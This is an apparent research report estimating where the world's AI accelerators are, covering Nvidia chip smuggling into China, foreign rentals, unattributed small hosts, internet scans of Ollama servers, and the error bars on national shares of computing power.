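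The amount that reached China is less certain than the headline figure. The indictment specifically describes $510 million of servers arriving there in April and May 2025, but it also states that most of the servers ordered were diverted to China. Epoch AI therefore uses a minimum of $1.25 billion.

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment containing about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 GPUs it did not catalogue make up almost 40% of the computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, in Epoch AI's list of cases.

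The chips missing from the inventory could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't inspect, so Epoch AI's assumption that anywhere from none to all of them reached China is reasonable. Chips that stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese customers would belong in an estimate of foreign rentals instead.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology, over suspected diversion of chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Megaspeed had already announced an internal investigation led by outside lawyers (PBS News, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*). No charges or court filings were public on 1 December (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*).

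In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical sense. The newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew about them. According to Grunewald and Fist, Nvidia has also said that illicit trade would burden its business. Nvidia made its statement about diversion before the Supermicro indictment and the action against Megaspeed.

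ChinaTalk also questions how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia wouldn't service them. That affects how much work the chips can do, but not how many are in China.

### Traces in trade and purchasing records

Trade data provide the best evidence that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors finding individual smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, which is $3.2 billion more than Malaysia recorded exporting to China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate didn't use this comparison, because Juniewicz published it five months later, in September 2026.

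If the gap consisted entirely of H100s at $30,000 each, it would represent about 107,000 H100e. If it consisted of Blackwell racks at their usual price, it would represent 160,000 to 220,000 H100e, or up to a third of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling. Smugglers' customers may have paid more than the usual price, which would mean fewer chips.

Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they were sent. An ordinary server made in Malaysia and sold to China through Hong Kong could appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia, but in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. Still, the gap suggests a substantial trade, and it would not include any smuggled chips that took other routes or that importers declared as something else. It is also unclear how many of the chips in the gap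 are already counted in the known cases.

Records of individual shipments cover much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 450 H100s. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) covers similar purchases.

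Seizures are just as small. Malaysian customs officers intercepted 72 servers worth about $13 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). That shipment and the $12.2 million seizure that October together equal less than 1% of the Malaysian trade gap. These records confirm that restricted chips reach China and move through the region, but they are almost no help in estimating the total.

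Chips that reach China or Hong Kong may not stay there. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia. None of the three smuggling models subtracts such sales from China's total.

Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwells in Chinese models. This is evidence that the developers used Blackwells, but it doesn't show that the chips are in China, because the developers could have rented them abroad.

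### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies have had much easier access to advanced chips outside China, where they have been able to rent them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that such rentals were neither secret nor illegal under US law at the time. Tencent, for example, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, equal to about 38,000 H100e.

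ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than any of the three groups of chips inside China. ChinaTalk assigned a size range to each known project in Southeast Asia, made similar allowances for other regions, and then scaled up the total to account for unreported projects. The largest uncertainty is the size of the cluster in Johor that links Oracle and ByteDance. ChinaTalk also asked the four major US cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, but none would say.

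King looked for upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted sales to China and chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, which left 16 million. Subtracting the computing power that US AI developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at Epoch AI's "Other" owners lowered the total to about 9 million. Chinese companies could reach this limit only if they rented every accelerator on the market.

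King's lower limit of 670,000 H100e comes from reports of actual rentals. She thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's figure is higher, partly because it includes an allowance for unreported projects, but the two are compatible. Both depend on public reports about rentals and could miss a large number of small contracts.

Researchers also disagree about whether Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in sending data over long distances probably prevents it. But according to Carnegie, Alibaba and ByteDance have used Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest models. Distance is unlikely to be a serious obstacle if all the chips for a training run are in the same place. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad matter more than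 the delay.

On 16 November 2026, the United States introduced licensing requirements for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen. This may change the supply of chips there, so earlier estimates of foreign rentals may be a poor guide to later growth, although the chips already in those countries are still there.

### Checks on the total

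The demand-side instalment of ChinaTalk's series checks the count by estimating how much computing power China would need to train and run its AI models. The result, about 2.8 million H100e, is almost the same as the supply-side total including foreign rentals. The two analysts didn't share their numbers until they had finished.

The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging but probably partly luck. According to the demand-side analysis, both could be wrong in ways that happen to match. The analysis assumes that 20% of capacity is in use, and an error of five percentage points would change the result by about 900,000 H100e, or half of the computing power that ChinaTalk places inside China. The check also can't distinguish a smuggled chip in Shenzhen from a rented one in Johor, since both can do the same work.

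An official Chinese figure could test the domestic total more directly. A reader of ChinaTalk's supply-side article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If officials measured 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, slightly below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100s for chips inside China. If they measured 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000, less than ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese-designed chips alone. The 16-bit reading is more plausible, but it is still unclear whether officials counted smuggled chips.

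## Why are small hosts the hardest to count?

According to Epoch AI, most chips smuggled into China seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. No public source lists what such companies own. Epoch AI can assign most of the computing power Nvidia has sold to the five hyperscalers, xAI, CoreWeave and official Chinese customers, but roughly a quarter has no named owner. Nvidia had sold the equivalent of just over 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the quarter without a named owner equals about 3.3 million H100s, more than Meta owns.

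Small hosts are those too small to appear by name in sales figures, company accounts or site databases. The residual includes most of the Nvidia data-centre chips that small hosts own, but it also includes the chips of some large owners, so it is a poor guide to how much computing power small hosts have.

### What is in the residual?

Neoclouds may own most of this compute. Nvidia reports 3 gigawatts for its neocloud partners, which leaves 2.15 gigawatts after subtracting CoreWeave's 0.85. If this is IT power, it could run 1.5 million H100s, or B200s equivalent to 2.6 million H100s. Epoch AI names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as other major neoclouds and thinks there are at least dozens more.

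"Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's marketing term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support to build their own countries' capabilities. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia sold roughly 9 million H100e that year, so 15% would be about 1.3 million.

The residual also includes universities, research laboratories, and companies that buy their own machines to keep control of their data. Some of the owners are well known. Tesla, for example, reported having 120,000 H100e for training at the end of September 2025, but Epoch AI puts it under "Other" in its charts.

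| Part of the residual | H100e, end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds other than CoreWeave | 1.5–2.6 million | Power capacity of Nvidia's neocloud partners |
| Sovereign AI projects | 1.3 million | 15% of Nvidia's 2025 sales |
| Smuggled into China | 0.29–1.6 million | Epoch AI's 90% interval |
| Tesla | 0.12 million | Tesla's figure for September |
| Total if nothing overlaps | 3.2–5.6 million | |

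Even if every figure were at the bottom of its range, the total would already fill the residual without counting universities, laboratories and ordinary companies. The categories almost certainly overlap, since companies own most sovereign AI projects and many of those companies are neoclouds. Nvidia says that customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK account for most of its sovereign AI sales. Nebius is based in the Netherlands and Nscale in the UK, so Nvidia could well count some of their purchases as sovereign AI.

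Revenue is an even weaker guide to what neoclouds own. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts neocloud revenue at over $25 billion in 2025. Subtracting CoreWeave's $5.1 billion leaves about $20 billion. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and is rented 80% of the time earns about $14,000 a year, so it would take about 1.4 million H100s to earn $20 billion.

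But another Synergy Research Group release, *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year*, counts OpenAI as the largest neocloud and includes its chatbot subscriptions. If the $25 billion uses the same definition, at least another $5 billion of it belongs to OpenAI, which owns almost none of the chips it uses. The remaining revenue would pay for no more than about 1.1 million H100s.

The holdings of the smallest neoclouds are also unclear. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that estimate refers to power, those 15 together had less than 0.85 gigawatts. More than 1.3 gigawatts of Nvidia's figure would then belong to neoclouds that are smaller or based elsewhere. At CoreWeave's average computing power per megawatt, this would be about 1.2 million H100e. However, Nvidia's partners may not be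 the same companies as those in CoreWeave's comparison, so the two figures may not be comparable.

### Why a residual is a poor measure

Any error in the estimates of the total or of the named owners also changes the residual. Suppose researchers estimate that there are 100 chips in the world and assign 80 of them to named owners, which leaves 20. If the true total is 105 and the 80 is correct, the residual should be 25. A 5% error in the total has changed the residual by a quarter. In general:

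% change in residual = % change in total × (total ÷ residual)

This formula assumes that the estimates for named owners stay the same when the total changes. But Epoch AI estimates the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips as a share of Nvidia's sales, so raising the sales estimate raises the estimates of their holdings too. It bases its estimates for xAI and CoreWeave on those companies' sites and power capacity, so these wouldn't change. If Nvidia's total sales were 5% higher, the residual would therefore be about 8% higher.

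Errors in the hyperscalers' share have a larger effect. If they own 63% of Nvidia computing power instead of 60%, the residual falls from 25% to 22% of the total, a drop of about an eighth.

Before it was corrected, a double count of Oracle's chips made the world total only about 5% too high but the residual about 30% too high.

If researchers underestimate what a named company owns, its uncounted chips also end up in the residual. For example, if SpaceX is the unnamed customer that had spent $24 billion on Nvidia hardware, and each H100e cost $20,000 to $30,000, it could own 250,000 to 650,000 H100e more than Epoch AI attributes to xAI. These chips would make up 8% to 20% of the residual, even though they would belong to one of the world's largest owners.

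### How a small host escapes each source

A private company might keep 800 H100s in rented space in a shared data centre. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $24 million, or about 0.01% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year to January 2026. The company would probably buy its servers from a distributor or server maker, so Nvidia might never learn its name. Nvidia's filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them, and most of these customers are server makers or other intermediaries.

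Private companies often don't have to publish detailed accounts. Listed neoclouds do, but their best-known figures can be targets rather than counts of installed GPUs. IREN, a listed neocloud that began as a bitcoin miner, is aiming for 140,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). Its AI cloud business brought in $33.6 million in the first quarter of the year. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour and 80% utilisation, about 6,000 to 10,000 GPUs would earn that much.

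Customs data would not help identify the hypothetical company's servers either. At $24 million, they would be less than 1% of the European Union's average monthly imports under the AI-related codes in 2025, and the published totals would not distinguish them from a bank's new office servers.

The company would also be too small to appear in a site database, because its chips need only about 1.2 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power, and a 100-megawatt site could run the chips of 85 companies this size.

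Satellite images wouldn't help either, because tenants of a shared building usually share its cooling equipment. A rack of 72 Blackwells draws about 150 kilowatts, or 0.3% of the capacity of a 50-megawatt building, so even a perfect estimate of the building's power wouldn't show whether the rack was there. Permits for backup generators normally name the building's operator and not its tenants.

### Lists of clusters and providers

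Researchers can try to count small hosts directly, starting with clusters that their owners have publicised. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 Hopper GPUs running in named clusters on 1 July 2026. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs by October 2025, so the index covers about 12% of them.

Six clusters hold 88% of the Hoppers in the index. The largest, xAI's Colossus 1, has 200,000, and the smallest, the German national supercomputer JUPITER, has 23,536. The index gives exact counts for national machines when their operators publish them, but its figures for private companies are estimates. It lists about 66,000 H100e at Tesla's Cortex cluster, just over half of what Tesla had reported for the whole company nine months earlier.

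The index also includes much smaller clusters of standalone Blackwells. Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 in Munich, SoftBank and South Korea's Naver have 4,000 each, and India's E2E Networks and South Korea's SK Telecom have about 1,000 each. The index lists no other standalone Blackwells, so it leaves out hosts with a few hundred.

Announcements can instead lead to overcounting, especially for sovereign projects. The index tracks about 2.1 million GPUs in Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia CPUs, but less than 5% were running in July. The rest include up to 600,000 planned by HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and 260,000 for a South Korean national programme.

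Lists of cloud providers include small companies but can miss some of them. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, rates 84 providers and tracks 209, up from 124 in October 2024. It reports 95% coverage by volume, presumably for the rated companies and including the hyperscalers. That percentage depends on an estimate of the whole market, which can't include the actual capacity of providers SemiAnalysis hadn't heard of.

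The number of providers can differ from the number of chip owners, because a broker may own no chips. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* notes that the rankings' first edition covered brokers, platforms and aggregators as well as cloud companies.

Nanos and colleagues also looked up who owned the internet addresses of the machines they rented. In numerous tests of smaller providers, the owner was Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. A researcher who added those providers' chips to the larger companies' would probably count some twice. The check isn't conclusive, because a company can use another company's network for its own machines.

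SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists 26 of 85 providers as "unavailable" because its testers couldn't verify their services. Some had sold all their capacity or served only governments. Others hadn't launched, although their marketing suggested they had. The category includes HUMAIN, Nscale and Megaspeed, which has imported at least 136,000 GPUs, so an unavailable provider isn't necessarily small.

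### Rental marketplaces

Some small owners rent out their machines through online marketplaces such as Vast.ai. The listings show the type of chip and its rental price, which is more than most small hosts publish. But an owner may list the same machine on two marketplaces, a reseller may list a machine that belongs to someone else, and a listing may describe hardware that the seller doesn't have.

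Listings can also disappear because customers have rented the machines. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a study of a cryptocurrency called Pearl, puts the number of budget machines on Vast.ai at about 2,000. Customers were renting about 57% of them before software for mining Pearl became popular, and about 94% afterwards. A count of only the unrented machines would have fallen from about 860 to about 120, a drop of 86%, even if no owner had removed a machine.

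That study also shows that a rented GPU may not be doing AI work. It estimates that mining took up about 740 of the 2,000 machines, and prices for this kind of machine rose by about 38%. At the earlier price of $0.15 an hour, renting out all 2,000 machines constantly would have earned only $2.6 million a year.

### Internet scans

Automated scans can find a host that runs an AI model if the model is left open to the internet. Most of these scans look for Ollama, a free program for running AI models on one's own computer. The table shows how much their results depend on the period and method.

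| Source | Period | Ollama servers found |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days | 152,137 |
| Shodan search engine | One search in 2026 | nearly 20,000 |

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched FOFA, an index of internet services, and report the first figure in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes the second, and *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports the other two.

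The totals over many months are much larger than the number of servers online at once. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once and found a persistent core of about 23,000, close to Shodan's figure. One computer may also appear as several hosts if its internet address changes, which is common on home connections. The number of exposed Ollama servers at any one time was therefore probably closer to 20,000 than to 175,000. Hou and colleagues' figure is harder to explain, but FOFA may have included servers that were no longer online.

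Many of these servers probably have no AI accelerator. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the models were in compressed 4-bit formats, and that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 4 to 7 gigabytes, which fits on many gaming cards or ordinary computers. Ollama can also pass requests to a model running in someone else's cloud, in which case the server needs no accelerator.

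Some servers are fakes. Elzer and colleagues set up four decoys to study attackers. The decoys advertised models such as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and waited a realistic time before each reply, but they ran no models. A scan based on the advertised models would have recorded four servers with powerful hardware.

Hou and colleagues found 320,102 exposed services across 15 programs, but this isn't a count of computers either. It includes 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, which people commonly run alongside Ollama, so the same computer could be counted twice. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services. Any accelerators those services use are already in the estimate for Amazon and shouldn't be added to the residual.

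The scans also miss the small hosts that matter most for a count of accelerators. Hou and colleagues found only 6,077 servers running vLLM, a program designed to serve many users efficiently. A well-run commercial host would normally keep such a server behind a login or on a private network, where the scans wouldn't find it.

### Universities and gaming cards

Research papers give some indication of which chips universities use. Air Street Press projects that AI papers in 2026 will mention the H100 and H200 9,823 times and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, 6,557 times. Academics therefore do a substantial amount of their AI work on gaming cards. But one mention can refer to a single card or to thousands of accelerators, and several papers can use the same machine.

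A survey of universities would be more direct, but the estimate would depend on which ones replied. Suppose half of 200 universities answered and reported 500 accelerators each. The total would be 50,000 if the others had none and 100,000 if they had as many. Universities with large clusters may be more willing to answer, and several might report the same shared supercomputer.

The residual excludes gaming cards because Nvidia reports their sales separately from its data-centre revenue. Shipments would give an upper limit on how many gaming cards could be used for AI, but most buyers want them for games. If Nvidia sold a million cards of one model and between 1% and 10% went to AI work, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 cards.

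### Estimating hosts that no list includes

Biologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. The method, known as capture-recapture, also works with two lists of hosts:

estimated total = hosts on list A × hosts on list B ÷ hosts on both lists

Suppose there are 1,000 small hosts, and list A contains 300 and list B contains 200. If being on one list makes a host no more or less likely to be on the other, about 30% of the hosts on list B, or 60, should also be on list A. The formula then gives 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000, the true number. The overlap would usually vary by chance between about 50 and 70, which would give estimates between about 860 and 1,200.

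The estimate can be much further off if the lists aren't independent or some hosts are easier to find than others.

| True total of 1,000 hosts | List A | List B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Lists that share sources | 300 | 200 | 120 | 500 |
| Lists that focus on different regions | 300 | 200 | 30 | 2,000 |
| 200 easy and 800 hard-to-find hosts | 220 | 220 | 164 | 295 |

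When two lists share sources, the same hosts tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. Anyone comparing the provider list from SemiAnalysis with the cluster list from Air Street Press would have this problem, because the cluster list names SemiAnalysis as one of its sources. Both lists also draw on information that companies choose to publish.

In the last row, each list includes 90% of the easy hosts and 5% of the hard ones. A private company with 800 GPUs and no need to advertise would be a hard one. Although the compilers work independently, the estimate is less than a third of the true number because nearly all the overlap comes from the easy hosts. This is probably the method's most serious weakness when it is used on small hosts, and adding more lists of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

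Mistakes in matching hosts usually have the opposite effect. SemiAnalysis lists some hosts under two names, such as Verda and DataCrunch, or Hyperstack and NexGen. If one list used only the first name and another used only the second, a researcher might miss the match, making the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

The internet scans are even less suitable for this method, which needs a population that stays much the same while researchers compile both lists. Applying the formula to the totals from Hou and colleagues and SentinelLABS would give about 272,000 servers if 100,000 were on both lists, and 544,000 if 50,000 were. But the overlap could be low just because servers had gone offline or changed address between the scans.

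### Many hosts, much less computing power

Even a good estimate of the number of small hosts wouldn't show how many accelerators they have. Unlisted hosts are probably smaller than listed ones, so multiplying the number of unlisted hosts by the average size of a listed host would overstate their computing power.

The figures from Nanos and colleagues suggest that provider size falls steeply. If the 84 rated providers have 95% of the volume, the other 125 tracked providers share the remaining 5%. King estimates that about 9 million H100e were available to rent at the end of 2025, so 5% would be 450,000 H100e, or an average of about 3,600 for each of the 125. Similarly, only nine neoclouds are among the 40 largest cloud providers by revenue, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years*.

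Exposed Ollama servers are even more numerous and even less powerful. If each of the 23,000 servers in SentinelLABS's persistent core had a full H100, a very generous assumption, together they would have about 0.1% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. On the same assumption, all 175,108 hosts would have less than 1%.

Missing thousands of small hosts can affect a national or world total less than misjudging one large site. It would take 10,000 hosts with 100 H100e each to match the Abilene campus. But anyone who needs every provider to cooperate would have to contact all 10,000 of those hosts, compared with one for Abilene.

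## How wide are the error bars when the sources are combined?

A full picture of where the world's AI accelerators are requires combining sales models, customs records, site databases and guesses about smuggling, and the errors in these sources differ greatly in size. Researchers can estimate the world total to within about 10%, but their estimates of how much computing power small hosts have could be wrong by a factor of three.

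### Six kinds of estimate on one scale

The table gives each error as a percentage or a factor either side of the estimate.

| What is estimated | Best source | Typical error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total, chips sold | Designers' revenue | 10% | Chip prices and chip families left out |
| A hyperscaler | Nvidia's statements and analysts' shares | 15–25% | Dividing Nvidia's sales among customers |
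| A well-documented neocloud | The company's own power figures | 10% | Mix of old and new chips |
| A country | Customs records, plus sales and smuggling estimates for China | 5% for the US; 20% too high to 50% too low for China; a factor of several for a small importer | Re-exports and smuggling |
| A single site | Satellite images, permits and company statements | A factor of 1.4 for power; about 2 for computing power | Unknown chip type |
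| All small hosts | What is left after subtracting named owners | A factor of 3 | No records of their own |

These are rough judgements. Where a company later disclosed a figure, they account for how far the estimate missed it, because the published ranges have sometimes been too narrow. Nvidia's own count of Blackwells was above the top of the sales model's range, and Amazon's count of Trainium2 chips was far below the 2 million that Epoch AI had been fairly confident of. Some figures have no range. Epoch AI warns that this means it has no probabilistic model for them, and that readers shouldn't treat them as certain.

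An error of 10% in the world total is about 2 million H100e, slightly more than the central estimate for all of China. The number of chips running is much less certain than the number sold. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The choice of what to count can matter more than the error bars. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 758,000 to 805,000 H100e of chips running at the end of 2025 and owned 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. These ranges don't overlap, so a researcher who compared one of them with somebody else's estimate of the other might look for a mistake where there was none.

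For a single site, two errors multiply: one in the power and one in the computing power per megawatt. If they are unrelated, the combined error is:

combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

Here *a* and *b* are the two separate factors. Suppose the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, and the analyst can't tell whether the site has H100s or B200s, which differ by a factor of about 1.8 in computing power per megawatt. The formula gives a combined factor of about 2. If both errors went in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 2.5. Weaker chips such as the H20 can make the error larger.

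The factor of 3 for small hosts comes from two very loose limits. The 125 smallest cloud providers that SemiAnalysis tracks might have about 450,000 H100e in total, while all the Nvidia chips without a named owner come to about 3.3 million. The true figure is probably between these, because the lower figure leaves out universities and private companies and the higher figure includes some very large owners.

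### Why national shares differ

Published figures for the US share of the world's AI computing power range from about 70% to over 90%, and figures for China's share from 3% to 15%. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in date, definition and coverage.

| Method | Date | US | China | What decides the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site database, Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Location of recorded sites |
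| Site database, Epoch AI | March 2026 | 91% | 3% | Location of recorded sites |
| Import data, Epoch AI | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | 10% | Where chips ended up |
| Ownership data, Epoch AI | End of 2025 | at least 78% | just over 5% | Where the owner is based |

The dates matter because the stock grows fast. Designers had sold roughly 9 million H100e by March 2025, about a quarter of what they had sold by the middle of 2026. A country's share could therefore change considerably between the first row and the third without either figure being wrong.

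The ownership and import figures differ mainly because one counts computing power by who owns it and the other by where it is. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. CoreWeave owned another 4% and xAI 3%, so US companies owned at least 78%. The import data imply that about 68% of the computing power sold before 2026 went to the United States. If both figures are right, US companies had at least 10% of the world total, or about 2 million H100e, in other countries.

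That amount is plausible. Chips outside both the United States and China came to very roughly 4.5 million H100e, so US companies would own at least 45% of them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* found that US companies operated 48% of foreign data centre projects, weighted by investment. The two percentages measure different things, but a much larger difference would have suggested a problem with the import or ownership data.

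何 also reports an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's frontier AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The Chinese verb translated here as "had", 掌握, is closer to "control" than to "host". The figure falls between the 68% for location and the 78% for ownership, so it could be a rough estimate of either.

Uneven coverage explains most of the 91%, because Epoch AI's researchers had looked much harder for US sites than for foreign ones. Changes in coverage also make the site database a poor guide to change over time. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the database covered about 27% of the world's deployed computing power in July 2026. By mid-September, it covered 44%. An increase that large could shift a country's share of the database by much more than its real share could change in two months.

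Liang's article also gives the recorded sites a combined 12 million H100e. If that were 27% of the world total, the total would be 44 million, far more than the roughly 33 million sold by then. The totals probably differ because the 12 million includes sites still under construction, while the 27% counts only chips already running.

Europe is another example of low coverage. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2025. But the European Union accounted for about 6% of the growth in AI-related imports in early 2025. If computing power were proportional to dollars, that share would be about 800,000 H100e for the year. Both could be true if many of Europe's accelerators are in data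 centres that are small or little known, or if some of the imports were re-exported. The paper also lists South Korea among the countries with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation, although Naver and SK Telecom have clusters of 4,000 and about 1,000 Blackwells.

The Federal Reserve (2026) calls the Chinese totals in Epoch AI's site data "lower-bound estimates" because coverage is limited. That is fair for the amount of computing power but not for China's share, because the database also misses most sites elsewhere. The 15% share in the 2025 version could therefore be too high, and a comparison with IDC's national total suggests that it was.

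### Working out China's share

China's share depends heavily on smuggling, but smuggled chips don't add to the world total. Nvidia booked the revenue when it delivered them to a server maker or cloud company, so they are already in the sales estimates. Assigning them to China only moves them from one owner to another. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers didn't get them from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they have to be subtracted from the residual. At the top of the smuggling range, they would make up nearly half of the residual.

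The calculation is:

China's share = (legal and domestic chips + smuggled chips) ÷ world total

Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100e of legal and domestic chips at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates the world total at 20.2 million, but this leaves out some chip families that could supply up to 10% of the true total. Including them could bring the total to about 22 million.

| Smuggled, H100e | China's total, H100e | Share of 20.2 million | Share of 22 million |
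|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (5th percentile) | 1.49 million | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 1.6 million (95th percentile) | 2.8 million | 13.9% | 12.7% |

China's share is therefore between about 7% and 13%, or up to 14% with the smaller world total. Smuggled chips would make up 19% of China's computing power in the top row and 57% in the bottom row. The 57% figure is why Epoch AI writes that the upper bound would mean most of China's computing power had been smuggled.

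The estimate of legal and domestic chips adds a smaller error. Using ChinaTalk's 1.37 million H100e instead of 1.2 million would raise the central share from about 9% to 10%. Using the US Commerce Department's low figure for Huawei's 2025 output would lower the share to about 7.5%.

Two choices of definition could also change China's share as much as smuggling does. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad, so counting chips by who uses them puts the Chinese share at about 14%. Counting each H20 as 1.2 H100s, which is roughly its value for serving models, would raise China's share from 9% to about 16%. That figure is too high, because the H200 and B200 are also better at serving models than their H100e ratings suggest, and a fair comparison would have to re-rate every chip.

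The central 9% is hard to reconcile with the 10% in the import data, though the percentages are close, because the import figure runs to the middle of 2026. By then, 10% of the world total was about 3.3 million H100e, so China would have had to add more than 1.4 million in six months. That is more than all the legal and domestic chips it had acquired by the end of 2025. Even at twice its 2025 pace, Huawei would have made only about half a million. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong could account for much of the rest if they had arrived by then and the dataset counts Hong Kong as part of China. Otherwise, smuggling may be nearer the top of its range, or the import data may put China's share too high.

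### How the estimates depend on each other

Agreement between two estimates is good evidence only if they could have been wrong in different ways. Many of the best estimates share inputs, and most of them come from Epoch AI.

| Epoch AI dataset | What it takes from other estimates | Evidence of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | World totals from the sales data; site estimates for xAI and partly for Amazon | Nvidia's statements, analysts' shares, capital spending |
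| Data centre sites | Likely chip types from the owners data | Images, permits, company statements |
| Site coverage | The site and sales data | Almost none |
| Chip components | Chip volumes from the sales data | Estimates of memory and packaging supply |
| Chip users | Google's and Meta's totals from the owners data | Power and spending reports |

Suppose a company opens a 100-megawatt site, and the owners data suggest that half of the site's power goes to H100s and half to B200s because the sales model attributes too little of Nvidia's revenue to Blackwell. The site would then count as about 94,000 H100e. If all the chips are really B200s, the correct figure is 120,000, so the site estimate is 22% too low. The estimate of what the company owns would be too low for the same reason, so the two estimates could match closely even though both are wrong.

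Epoch AI uses only the independent parts of the owners data to work out which chips a site contains. That prevents circular reasoning, but it doesn't remove errors already in the sales data.

Some arithmetic shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two estimates each have a typical error of 20%, and a researcher takes their average:

error of the average = 20% × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average has an error of 14% if *r* is 0, 17% if it is 0.5 and 20% if it is 1. Adding more estimates of the same kind helps little. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred estimates would still have an error of about 14%, the same as the average of two estimates with unrelated errors.

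Nobody has measured these correlations for accelerator estimates, but the correlation between the smuggling estimates must be high because Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and CNAS use much of the same model.

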